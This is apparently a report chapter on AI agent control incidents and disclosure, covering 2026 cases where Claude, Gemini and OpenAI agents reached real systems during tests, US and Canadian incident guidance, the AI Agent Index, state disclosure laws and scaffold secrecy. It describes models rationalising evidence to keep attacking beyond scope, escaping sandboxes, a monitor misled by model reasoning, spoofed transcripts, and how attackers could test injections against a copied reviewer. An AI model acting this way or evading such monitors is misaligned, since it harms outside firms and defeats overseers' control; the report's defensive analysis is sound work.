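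Anthropic now judges that the models' conduct was misaligned because they interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing and pursued their task recklessly. The company regrets relying on what the models said they believed. It found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyber attack, but its follow-up tests make this less certain. When given software tasks that were unrelated to security and impossible to complete without crossing the sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. A coding agent may well meet such a task in ordinary work, although how often is unknown.

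### Why earlier tests did not reveal the problem

The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, about one in 23,500, led to unauthorised access. If such runs occurred at random, a sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one.

Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. When it built a test that resembled the incidents, with an impossible exercise and unclear boundaries, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. More repetitions of the existing tests would have been the wrong remedy, because the situation was rare and those tests did not include it. Developers of other agents therefore have a reason to vary the circumstances of a test before adding more runs of the same kind.

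The 82% is probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. The result is hard to interpret because the environment was in fact simulated. A model might behave better if it thought the systems were real, or it might find reasons to think they were not, as Mythos 5 did.

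### Which principles failed

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, writes that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of case, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

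The table compares these cases with the published principles.

| Case | Absent | Present but failed | Would have limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Irregular's exercises | Runtime assurance: no live monitor halted the runs | Least privilege: the environment should have had no internet access | A check of the connection before each run, and a monitor able to end it |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test | Isolation from the internet, by design | Limits on which actions the model could take | A monitor that ended the run at the first action outside its scope |
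| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Outside monitoring, according to experts Johnson cites | Isolation from the internet and between agents | A way to halt every agent once some began to communicate |
| Meta's and Google's models | Outside monitoring, according to the same experts | Containment of the test | Blocking all outgoing traffic except to approved addresses |

The experts spoke about the summer's test environments in general, so the entries on monitoring at OpenAI, Meta and Google are less certain than those on Anthropic.

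In most of these cases, the developers intended to apply least privilege, but intending to isolate an agent protects nobody if the connection is open. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred in properly isolated environments. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on this single layer of defence. OpenAI's case was harder to prevent because its models got out through a previously unknown flaw. Checking the configuration would not have found it, so a second layer was necessary.

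Anthropic could audit its agents and find the incidents because it had kept transcripts, but it took about seven months to discover the January incident. It later searched 481 million of the transcripts and found no other case as serious. OpenAI's records were less dependable. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed, which is a strong reason to keep a log that the agents cannot write to.

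Seeing an agent's reasoning made one monitor less effective. Anthropic ran a monitor designed to review transcripts afterwards on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged about 1% of the model's actions. The figure rose to about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, which had led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Claude Code's auto mode, whose reviewer never receives the agent's reasoning, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's case looked too much like a normal exercise.

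Interruptibility means people can stop an agent, but in the January incident the agent tried to stop itself and couldn't. A scaffold should therefore give the model a tool for ending its own run. For the invoice agent, this could be a "return to clerk" call that works even when every other tool has failed.

The incidents also show that outside testers can share control of an agent by deciding what it can reach. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the Claude cases as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations and links them to earlier reports of breaches at three AI labs that involved one vendor. Anthropic now asks outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to verify isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each exercise has a solution, and monitor runs live. It also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions ("You should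 not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false ("You do not have internet access").

Most of these measures are established practice. Casper and Mindermann wrote in July that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers did not have enough incentive to adopt them.

### Ten practices for control incidents

In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber security agency), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to deployers. In *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, Hale (2026) notes that they focus particularly on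 models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator uses to set the scope of its task or ensure human oversight. These policies can be explicit or implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but had a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

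If the invoice agent found a way to raise its own payment limit and used it, that would be a control incident. If it tried and the bank refused, the attempt would probably be a near-miss. But if a hostile email caused it to pay a thief, NIST, NSA and CISA would count the payment as instructed, so prompt injection would not make it a control incident. It could still be a cyber security incident, because that category is defined by the system harmed, whereas a control incident is defined by the agent that causes the harm.

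The word "implicit" matters for the Claude cases because any operator of such an exercise expects the model to leave real companies alone, even without saying so. The prompts set no limits on which systems the models could attack, so on a strict reading, Opus 4.7 might have broken no rule.

The ten practices follow the usual stages of handling a cyber security incident. The invoice agent examples in the last column are not part of the agencies' text.

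| Stage | Practices | Related principles | What the developer might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Least privilege, adversarial resilience | Block unknown payees and rehearse a wrongful payment |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Runtime assurance | Attempt a forbidden test payment and see whether the alarm sounds |
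| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence. 6. Mitigating and shutting down the activity | Auditability, interruptibility | Save the logs and revoke every sub-agent's credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | Validated deployment | Reproduce the failure with dummy money and confirm the fix |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties. 9. Notifying government. 10. Sharing information publicly | None directly | Tell the supplier whose money went astray |

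The first practice turns the broad principle of least privilege into specific steps. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to restrict network access to an approved list where possible, and to route all of it through a monitored gateway. Agents should communicate with each other only through intended channels. Their instructions should state the scope of the task, and the organisation should be able to terminate them rapidly. An outsider could have shown that Irregular's exercises fell short on network access and scope. "Where possible" and "rapidly" are more open to interpretation, and a developer who took an hour to stop an agent might claim to have complied.

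The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A developer following this practice would have planned for an open connection that nobody knew about, so the summer's incidents should not be judged as just bad luck.

The agencies also want organisations to score the severity of incidents and near-misses, run drills, and work with independent auditors. For the invoice agent, a drill might begin with a supplier calling on a Friday evening and measure how long the staff take to stop all forty sub-agents.

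Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies had come to depend almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test. There is too much data for human reviewers to read. But a monitor can be persuaded by the reasoning of the model it watches, as happened in the Mythos 5 case, so developers who rely on monitors this heavily need to test them on transcripts of known misconduct.

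According to Johnson, the guidance calls for executives to be more involved in pausing and resuming a project, and to learn the relevant risks first. Anthropic did something similar before the practices appeared, when it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them only after its new rules for testers were in place.

### Work still under way in the United States and Canada

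NIST had begun work on the subject before the summer's incidents. At a workshop in May 2026, attended by more than 400 people, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, presented the federal mandate for this work, which is to add AI to the procedures that government and business already use for other incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, IR 8621, in November. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so it is broader than the October practices.

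IR 8621 records participants' views and sets no requirements. Its proposed future work includes updating NIST's general guidelines on incident response, collecting better evidence, and clarifying who is responsible for what among model developers, deployers and users. Clarifying responsibility matters most for ordinary agents. If the invoice agent pays a stranger, no single party can reconstruct the event alone, because the firm has the bank statement, the agent developer has the log and the model developer may have the model's reasoning.

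Canada's federal recommendations focus on containment, outlining how organisations can restrict agents' access and limit the damage if something goes wrong. They are therefore relevant to a firm that only uses an invoice agent, whereas the American practices are mainly for those who train and test agents. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre, created the recommendations, according to Kervin's report of 4 December, *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (2026).

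### What the guidance offers affected outsiders

An agent's victims may have no connection with its developer. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the American guidance for leaving these victims "dangerously exposed".

The first of the three practices on reporting concerns affected parties, and the section on preparation recommends that organisations set up a channel for third parties to report incidents. NIST's workshop had offered outsiders less. NIST's slides from the event, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as formal notification to a government body, and information sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Neither definition clearly includes telling a company that an agent has just copied its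 database.

Anthropic's disclosures show that the practices on detection and containment would help outsiders more than those on reporting. The company notified the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents, but the earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations it initially reached had noticed nothing for up to three months, so a reporting channel would not have helped them.

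Publishing more about incidents can also conflict with victims' interests. Anthropic promised to release the transcript of the PyPI incident but withheld the others to protect the organisations involved. A developer could give the same reason to hide its own mistakes, and outsiders would have difficulty telling whether it was protecting victims or itself.

Parnes's criticism is strongest on enforcement. The practices are voluntary, so a victim has no right under them to a warning, the agent's logs or help with repairs. Binding US rules on reporting cyber incidents are on the way for critical infrastructure, but important details were still unsettled in September, according to *US* (Poireault, 2026), a feature in Infosecurity Magazine. Many firms that an agent might reach by accident are not critical infrastructure.

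For now, firms outside the developer have to make some preparations themselves. SANS, a cyber security training organisation, suggests that firms ask whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. A firm can answer those questions in advance for vendors it knows. But a model can also enter the systems of a firm that was not its intended target, as Mythos 5 did with a security company, and that firm may have no contract with the developer and not know whom to call.

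## What developers disclose about their agents

A firm preparing for an agent's failures depends on what the developer discloses. Developers publish principles, descriptions of the safeguards meant to implement them, test results showing how often those safeguards worked, and reports of what went wrong in real use.

A developer can easily publish principles and nothing else, because principles don't describe specific mechanisms that could turn out to be missing or report results that could look bad. Test results are more useful but go out of date faster. If the developer replaces the model in the invoice agent, its principles still apply and the bank's safeguards may still work, but last month's tests were run on a different agent.

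### How the AI Agent Index was made

The 2025 AI Agent Index is the fullest survey of what agent developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues began by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for significant agents, and got 95 candidates. They compared this list with other directories and consulted two experts on Chinese products.

A product that passed the tests of agency also had to be important enough to include, which meant that it had at least 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub or drew at least 10,000 searches, that its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or that the developer took part in one of several safety and transparency initiatives. The product also had to be on public sale or free to use, work without software engineering, and handle general tasks. The last condition excluded agents that only write code or only analyse contracts, and would probably exclude the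 invoice agent. Thirty products remained: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms.

For each of the 30 agents, the researchers filled in 45 fields in six groups: the product, the company and its accountability, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, conduct towards websites and other systems, and safety. They used only public information and ran no experiments. Seven researchers each filled in the fields they knew best for all 30 agents, and a colleague reviewed every entry. Reviewers disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 entries and settled them by discussion. The team then had GPT-5.2 search for errors and checked its suggestions by hand.

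On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent every company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% had responded by publication, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Most entries therefore rest on the researchers' own reading of websites and manuals, without confirmation from the developers.

### What was public at the end of 2025

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks the developer evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark scores, programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 92 of the 1,110 entries in the other 37 fields (about 8%). Developers readily explain what an agent costs and which programs it connects to.

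Enterprise platforms had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, against 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Far fewer agents had published test results than had a safety framework or a documented guardrail:

| Kind of disclosure | What Staufer and colleagues found for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Principles | 15 refer to a published safety framework |
| Descriptions of safeguards | 21 have some documented guardrail, and 9 have a documented sandbox |
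| Test results | 25 have no published internal safety results, and 23 have no information on third-party testing |
| Incident reports | 8 have known incidents or reported security concerns |

The last row says little about developers' openness, since security researchers or affected parties had already made these incidents public.

Developers report tests and risks in system cards, most of which describe a model rather than an agent. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index website, these are also the only four of the 13 most autonomous agents whose developers disclose any safety evaluations of the agent's actions.

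The count of four is generous, because Staufer and colleagues say in a case study in the same paper that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card. Their entry for Claude Code cites a section on agentic misuse in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model rather than an agent. Such a section can be informative, but it doesn't describe a specific product's tools and default permissions.

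Claude Code was the best-documented agent, with information in all eight safety fields. For example, Anthropic explains that its sandbox lets Claude Code write only to the folder where it started and that folder's subfolders. A user can check this by asking it to save a file somewhere else. Moonshot AI's agent and Manus came last, with information in one field each.

These totals measure whether developers have published anything, regardless of its quality. Entries that aren't empty average 14 words. HubSpot reports that PacketLabs carried out penetration testing (attempts to break in) on HubSpot's Breeze agents, but it gives neither the methods nor the results. Perplexity has published research on preventing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety results for its Comet browser, one of the most autonomous products in the index.

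The first edition of the AI Agent Index, which covered 67 systems up to the end of 2024, also found limited information on how developers manage risk. Comparing it with the 2025 edition can't show whether disclosure has improved, because the first edition included many smaller projects, some from universities, and only nine of the 2025 fields are unchanged.

### What "none found" means

In the index, "none found" means that the researchers found no public information. They wrote "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. If the invoice agent's developer had tested the stop button 500 times but shown the results only to customers who signed a confidentiality agreement, the entry would be "none found". The entry would be the same if the developer had never tested the button.

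The researchers read documents only in English and Mandarin, so they may also have missed safeguards described in other languages. Of the five developers incorporated in China, only Z.ai had published a safety framework, though Staufer and colleagues caution that the others may have practices they haven't made public.

The incidents field is the easiest to misread. An agent with no known incidents may be very safe, or it may have few users and no one looking for problems. Security researchers pay far more attention to ChatGPT than to a small invoicing product.

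Still, poor searching is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since the same team found information for 92% of the entries outside safety. For a firm choosing an agent, a test it cannot see is not much more useful than no test, so the firm should ask the developer about any entry marked "none found" before signing a contract.

### What the leading developers have published since

The index stops at 31 December 2025. Since then, the companies that already disclosed the most have published more about their agents' failures. Anthropic released the error rates of Claude Code's auto mode and accounts of its four test incidents. OpenAI released its Auto-review results and disclosed the Hugging Face escape. Google and Meta confirmed incidents of their own.

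Some of these disclosures include results for a particular scaffold, even unflattering ones, which were scarce in 2025. But all four companies develop their own models, and the best-known incidents happened in tests run by the companies or their contractors. A firm that buys an agent from a smaller developer learns little about that agent from these disclosures. The companies also chose most of what they measured and published.

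### Which laws compel publication

Most of this disclosure is voluntary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, a document describing how a company plans to manage risks from its most capable models. They note that a few jurisdictions are beginning to require such practices by law.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the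 role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 doesn't apply to the developer of the invoice agent, who builds a scaffold around someone else's model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, confirms that the California and New York laws place duties only on model developers.

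A scaffold can matter indirectly under SB 53 because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. However, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, to meet the threshold. The invoice agent would have to misdirect roughly half a million payments of 1,840 euros each to cause that much damage.

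The duty to report incidents is similarly narrow. A frontier developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The term covers certain events that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic's four incidents would probably not qualify on the facts it has published, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill had narrowed some incident categories to those that result in harm.

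Reports that qualify are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the public gets an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, concludes that the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, from MultiState, says the three states' definitions and requirements are nearly identical and all focus on frontier models and the most severe harms. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, and that Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. None of these laws would require an ordinary agent developer to publish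 its agents' permissions or test results.

The state laws may change. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it yet. California's legislators have also proposed more AI bills, including some on independent oversight.

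In the European Union, the AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, but the duties apply whether or not they sign. Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*), though the public may see much less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of a fuller document for the EU.

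In its framework under the European code, OpenAI treats the scaffold as a reason to reassess the model. OpenAI says it will update its report on a model if the way it integrates the model into its own systems materially increases the risk. It considers a single test of a model's capabilities a lower bound, partly because better scaffolds may draw out more. OpenAI does not promise in the framework to describe each agent's tools, approval gates or stop controls.

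Companies required to publish a safety framework may publish little more than principles. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept them. The scores cover only the documents, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

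This vagueness protects developers under SB 53. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but a promise to act "as appropriate" is very hard to break. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had sometimes weakened commitments without a clear justification. The law handles this problem better, because a large developer in California must now publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and give its reasons.

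### Agents used inside AI companies

AI companies also use agents internally to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. These agents may have access to the company's most sensitive systems, but customers never see them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, although an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the State Assembly's analysis.

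The European code calls for a description of how a model has been used, including to develop and oversee other models. But neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what companies should reveal about internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Their definition of internal use covers models that are also on public sale, if the company uses them for tasks that shape its own research or infrastructure. A definition limited to unreleased models would miss an agent that customers can buy and that also edits the company's training code.

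Their proposal covers four subjects:

| Subject | Examples of what a company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research and coding, and how the internal model relates to public ones |
| Usage | Which tasks the models perform, how long they run without human direction, and what share of changes to training systems an expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | Which monitors are in place, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool them |
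| Governance | Which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour |

The questions on usage and mitigations are the most useful for judging an agent, since the answers depend on the scaffold and the people around it. A company might state that its agents run unattended for up to eight hours and that experts review 90% of the agents' changes to the training code. An auditor could check the second figure against the company's records of who approved each change, but could not do the same with a statement that agents operate "with appropriate oversight".

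Charnock and colleagues would limit public disclosure to summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside parties. Companies have already done some of this. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases, and Anthropic has shared internal materials with the evaluator METR. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, which is a good reason to let outsiders test the monitors as well as read about them.

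The proposed capability scores seem likely to stop being useful sooner than the share of changes that people review. Charnock and colleagues suggest updating the scores at every major internal model change or every 90 days, whichever comes first, but acknowledge that the leading models may soon reach the top of the suggested tests.

### A one-page disclosure for the invoice agent

An agent developer can publish something that outsiders can check, even if no law requires it. The page below is an invented example for the invoice agent. It assumes the developer offers a test account with dummy money and a mailbox that testers can fill.

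**Invoice agent: disclosure of 1 December 2026**

| Item | What the developer states | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Scaffold 2.4 and model M-3, both in use since 3 November. Sub-agents use the same model. | Look for both version numbers in the log. |
| Permissions | The agent reads the invoices mailbox, orders and supplier records. It cannot send mail, open payroll files or edit supplier records. The bank lets it pay only listed accounts, up to 2,000 euros each time and 10,000 a day. | Request a payroll file, a payment of 2,001 euros and a payment to an unlisted account. All three should fail. |
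| Approval points | The clerk must approve any invoice that has no matching order, names a new account or repeats an earlier order number. Other payments go through without approval. | Submit one invoice of each kind and see whether the agent waits. |
| Stop controls | The stop button ends the run and all sub-agents within 10 seconds and cancels their access to the bank. It cannot recall a payment that the bank has accepted. | Press stop at 20 different moments, then read the bank statement. |
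| Logs | The log holds every tool call, its result, the sub-agent and the approver. The firm keeps payment records for seven years and email text for 90 days. | Compare a week of the log with the bank statement. |
| Tests | From 3 to 14 November, on the versions above. Ordinary invoices: 2 wrong payments in 3,000. Hostile emails: the model requested a forbidden payment in 4 of 500 cases, and the bank refused all 4. Stops during a payment: 3 of 200 payments still went out. Not tested: handwritten invoices. Outside testing: none. | Ask for the test files and rerun a sample. |
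| Known failures | If the clerk stops a run during a payment and restarts it, the agent may pay twice. It will pay a false invoice that matches a real order and a listed account. One customer paid 650 euros twice in September and recovered the money. | Stop and restart a run during a test payment. |

The developer reports the model's failures separately from the bank's refusals. If it had written only that no attack succeeded, a firm whose bank could not enforce a list of accounts might have expected the same protection, even though it would have been exposed to the four forbidden payments. Based on the results for ordinary invoices, a firm that pays 5,000 invoices a year should expect about three wrong payments, if its invoices resemble those in the test.

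A blank in the AI Agent Index could mean that the developer forgot to answer, had something to hide or never ran the test. Writing "not tested" or "none" removes this ambiguity. Version numbers let a reader see when a change of model has made the results outdated.

The developer can't complete the page alone for every customer. Staufer and colleagues describe an enterprise agent as the joint product of the platform and the business that configures it, neither of which can see everything the other has done. The developer can state the defaults and the widest permissions it allows. The business then has to add its own choices, such as a higher payment limit or access to a second mailbox, and those choices may mean the published tests no longer apply.

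Outsiders can check most of the page with the test account, but they can't easily tell whether the list of known failures is complete. They can confirm the double payment, but to find an incident that the developer left out, they would need access to the developer's own records or a customer willing to talk. Publishing the payment limits could also help a thief, who would learn to keep forged invoices below 2,000 euros. A developer could reasonably disclose that the bank enforces a limit and give the figure only to customers and testers.

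## Why developers keep agent designs private

Developers seldom explain what they leave out, so most accounts of their motives are guesses. The few reasons on record come mainly from Anthropic. It wrote in 2023 that it rarely published research on capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress. In November 2026 it redacted evidence from METR's assessment of its research, saying the evidence could help other developers advance faster. Anthropic also tried to have leaked copies of Claude Code's source code removed from GitHub, which suggests a commercial motive. Yet Claude Code was the best-documented agent in the AI Agent Index, and most of the index's 135 empty safety entries belong to other developers.

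### The competitive argument

The most familiar defence of secrecy is commercial. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The scaffold is commercially valuable.
2. Publishing it lets rivals copy it.
3. Nobody can separate the parts that matter for safety from the parts that make money.
4. It is therefore reasonable to keep the whole design secret.

There is good evidence that scaffolds are valuable. A different scaffold raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by about 37 points. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to pay $60 billion for the maker of Cursor, a coding agent, according to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven other coding agents. That price also covers Cursor's customers and brand, so it doesn't show what the scaffold alone is worth.

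The basic loop seems to account for little of this value. Mini-SWE-agent, a public research scaffold of roughly 100 lines with a single tool, reportedly solves more than 74% of the real software problems in a test called SWE-bench Verified. In spring 2026, the reported figures were 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex, whose scaffolds are thousands of times larger. The developers ran their own tests with different models, so we can't use these figures to rank the scaffolds, but they show that a capable model can solve most of these problems with a simple scaffold. Barbaste and colleagues find that most of the extra code in commercial products serves other purposes, such as safety, ease of use and connections to other software.

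### What followed the exposure of Claude Code

An accident on 31 March 2026 tested the second premise. Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program customers run to the code its engineers wrote. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the file pointed to a downloadable archive of about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. The security researcher Chaofan Shou announced the discovery on X, and within hours others had copied the code to GitHub, a site for sharing software.

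Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said no customer data or credentials were exposed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). The leak exposed the scaffold, including about 40 tools with their permission checks, the logic for coordinating sub-agents, and several unreleased features, but not the weights of the Claude models. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

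After the Claude Code leak, Anthropic sent GitHub copyright notices covering about 8,100 repositories, then narrowed its demand to one repository and 96 copies of it (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). By then a rewrite of Claude Code, called Claw Code, was circulating. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* attributes it to the developer Sigrid Jin, who used OpenAI's Codex. Its makers say it contains none of Anthropic's files. About 100,000 GitHub users had starred it within days, which shows that outsiders can quickly reproduce an exposed design.

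The leak's benefit to competitors is less certain. heise online calls it a gold mine for them but gives no example of a product that improved because of it. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight scaffolds from April and July 2026 and found a lot of imitation. Codex had adopted the exact names of Claude Code's hooks, which are points where a user's own script can run, and it could import a user's saved Claude Code sessions. But OpenAI could have done both without the leak, because users need the hook names to write scripts and the sessions are stored on users' own computers.

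Open scaffolds provide clearer evidence of copying. Alibaba built Qwen Code from Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that anyone may copy and modify. Google has since introduced a closed successor, Antigravity CLI. The change fits the competitive argument, but Barbaste and colleagues do not report Google's reason for it. OpenAI and Mistral were still developing their coding scaffolds openly in July, even though OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic. A company can evidently sell a coding agent without hiding its scaffold, at least if it also sells the underlying model.

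The limits of copyright give developers another reason for secrecy. The law firm Venable warns in *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) that copyright does not protect code written largely by AI. Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code. If a court found that too little of the code was human work, Anthropic would depend more on trade secret protection, which it would lose by publishing the code. Nobody has tested in court whether Claw Code infringes Anthropic's rights.

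So the second premise is largely true of source code, though a copy goes out of date quickly. Claude Code had reached version 2.1.206 by July, more than a hundred version numbers after the leaked version.

### Whether safeguards can be published separately

The third premise is the weakest. Barbaste and colleagues treat safety and permissions as one of seven subsystems in a scaffold, along with others such as memory and tools. Anthropic has released the code for Claude Code's sandbox so that other teams can build safer agents, but keeps the rest of the product closed. In May 2026 it also published an overview of the sandboxes in three of its products. Willison (2026) praised the overview, which included risks that Anthropic had missed.

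Some safeguards can come from a company other than the agent's developer. For example, Omnigent, a program from the data company Databricks, runs agents from several companies under its own permission rules and spending limits. The separation between agent and safeguards is incomplete, however, because Omnigent provides the sandbox for Claude Code but relies on the one built into Codex.

Performance and safety are harder to separate in the design of memory. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which software automatically improved a coding scaffold. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points to the scaffold's score, while new tools added 3.3. A developer might reasonably refuse to publish how its agent's memory works. But memory also matters for safety, because a scaffold can lose an instruction that the agent still needs.

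But the developer can still disclose what the memory does. For example, it could state that summaries never remove a clerk's instruction to hold a payment, and report how many of 500 test runs broke this rule. A rival would learn what to aim for but not how to achieve it. The one-page disclosure for the invoice agent also contains no source code.

The competitive argument therefore justifies keeping source code and some methods private, but not hiding which actions need approval or how often the stop button fails. Publishing a poor test result could reduce the developer's sales because customers would learn something they want to know, not because a rival could copy it.

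### Secrecy as protection against attackers

Attackers can also read whatever a developer publishes. After the Claude Code leak, a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ argued that knowing where a scaffold applies its defences against prompt injection makes them easier to bypass. Roy Paz, a security researcher interviewed by Nolan, thought that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help sophisticated attackers. Neither was describing an attack that had happened.

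The classic objection to secrecy comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is small and easy to change, but many people have to know how a system works, and its owner can't easily replace the design once it leaks.

The invoice agent's strongest safeguards meet this standard. A thief who learns that the bank pays only listed suppliers still can't add an account to the list. Editing the list requires a secret credential, which the firm's staff hold and can replace in minutes. By contrast, a filter that blocks emails containing certain phrases is nearly useless once the thief knows the phrases.

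Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, applies less well to a second model that reviews an agent's actions, because the reviewer has no key. An attacker who knows which model a firm uses as its reviewer and has its exact instructions can set up a private copy, try thousands of emails against it, and send the firm only the one that worked. Without those details, the attacker has to experiment on the live system, where somebody may notice. This is the best security argument for withholding a reviewer's instructions. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use published details of its monitors to evade them.

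This secrecy may not last. A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the prompts in Claude Code were already readable in the program on every customer's computer. A developer that relies on secrecy should test its agent against an attacker who has the full instructions, and publish how often that attacker succeeds. It can disclose where its safeguards run while withholding the exact wording of its instructions, unrepaired flaws and each customer's limits.

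### Legal exposure and the cost of documentation

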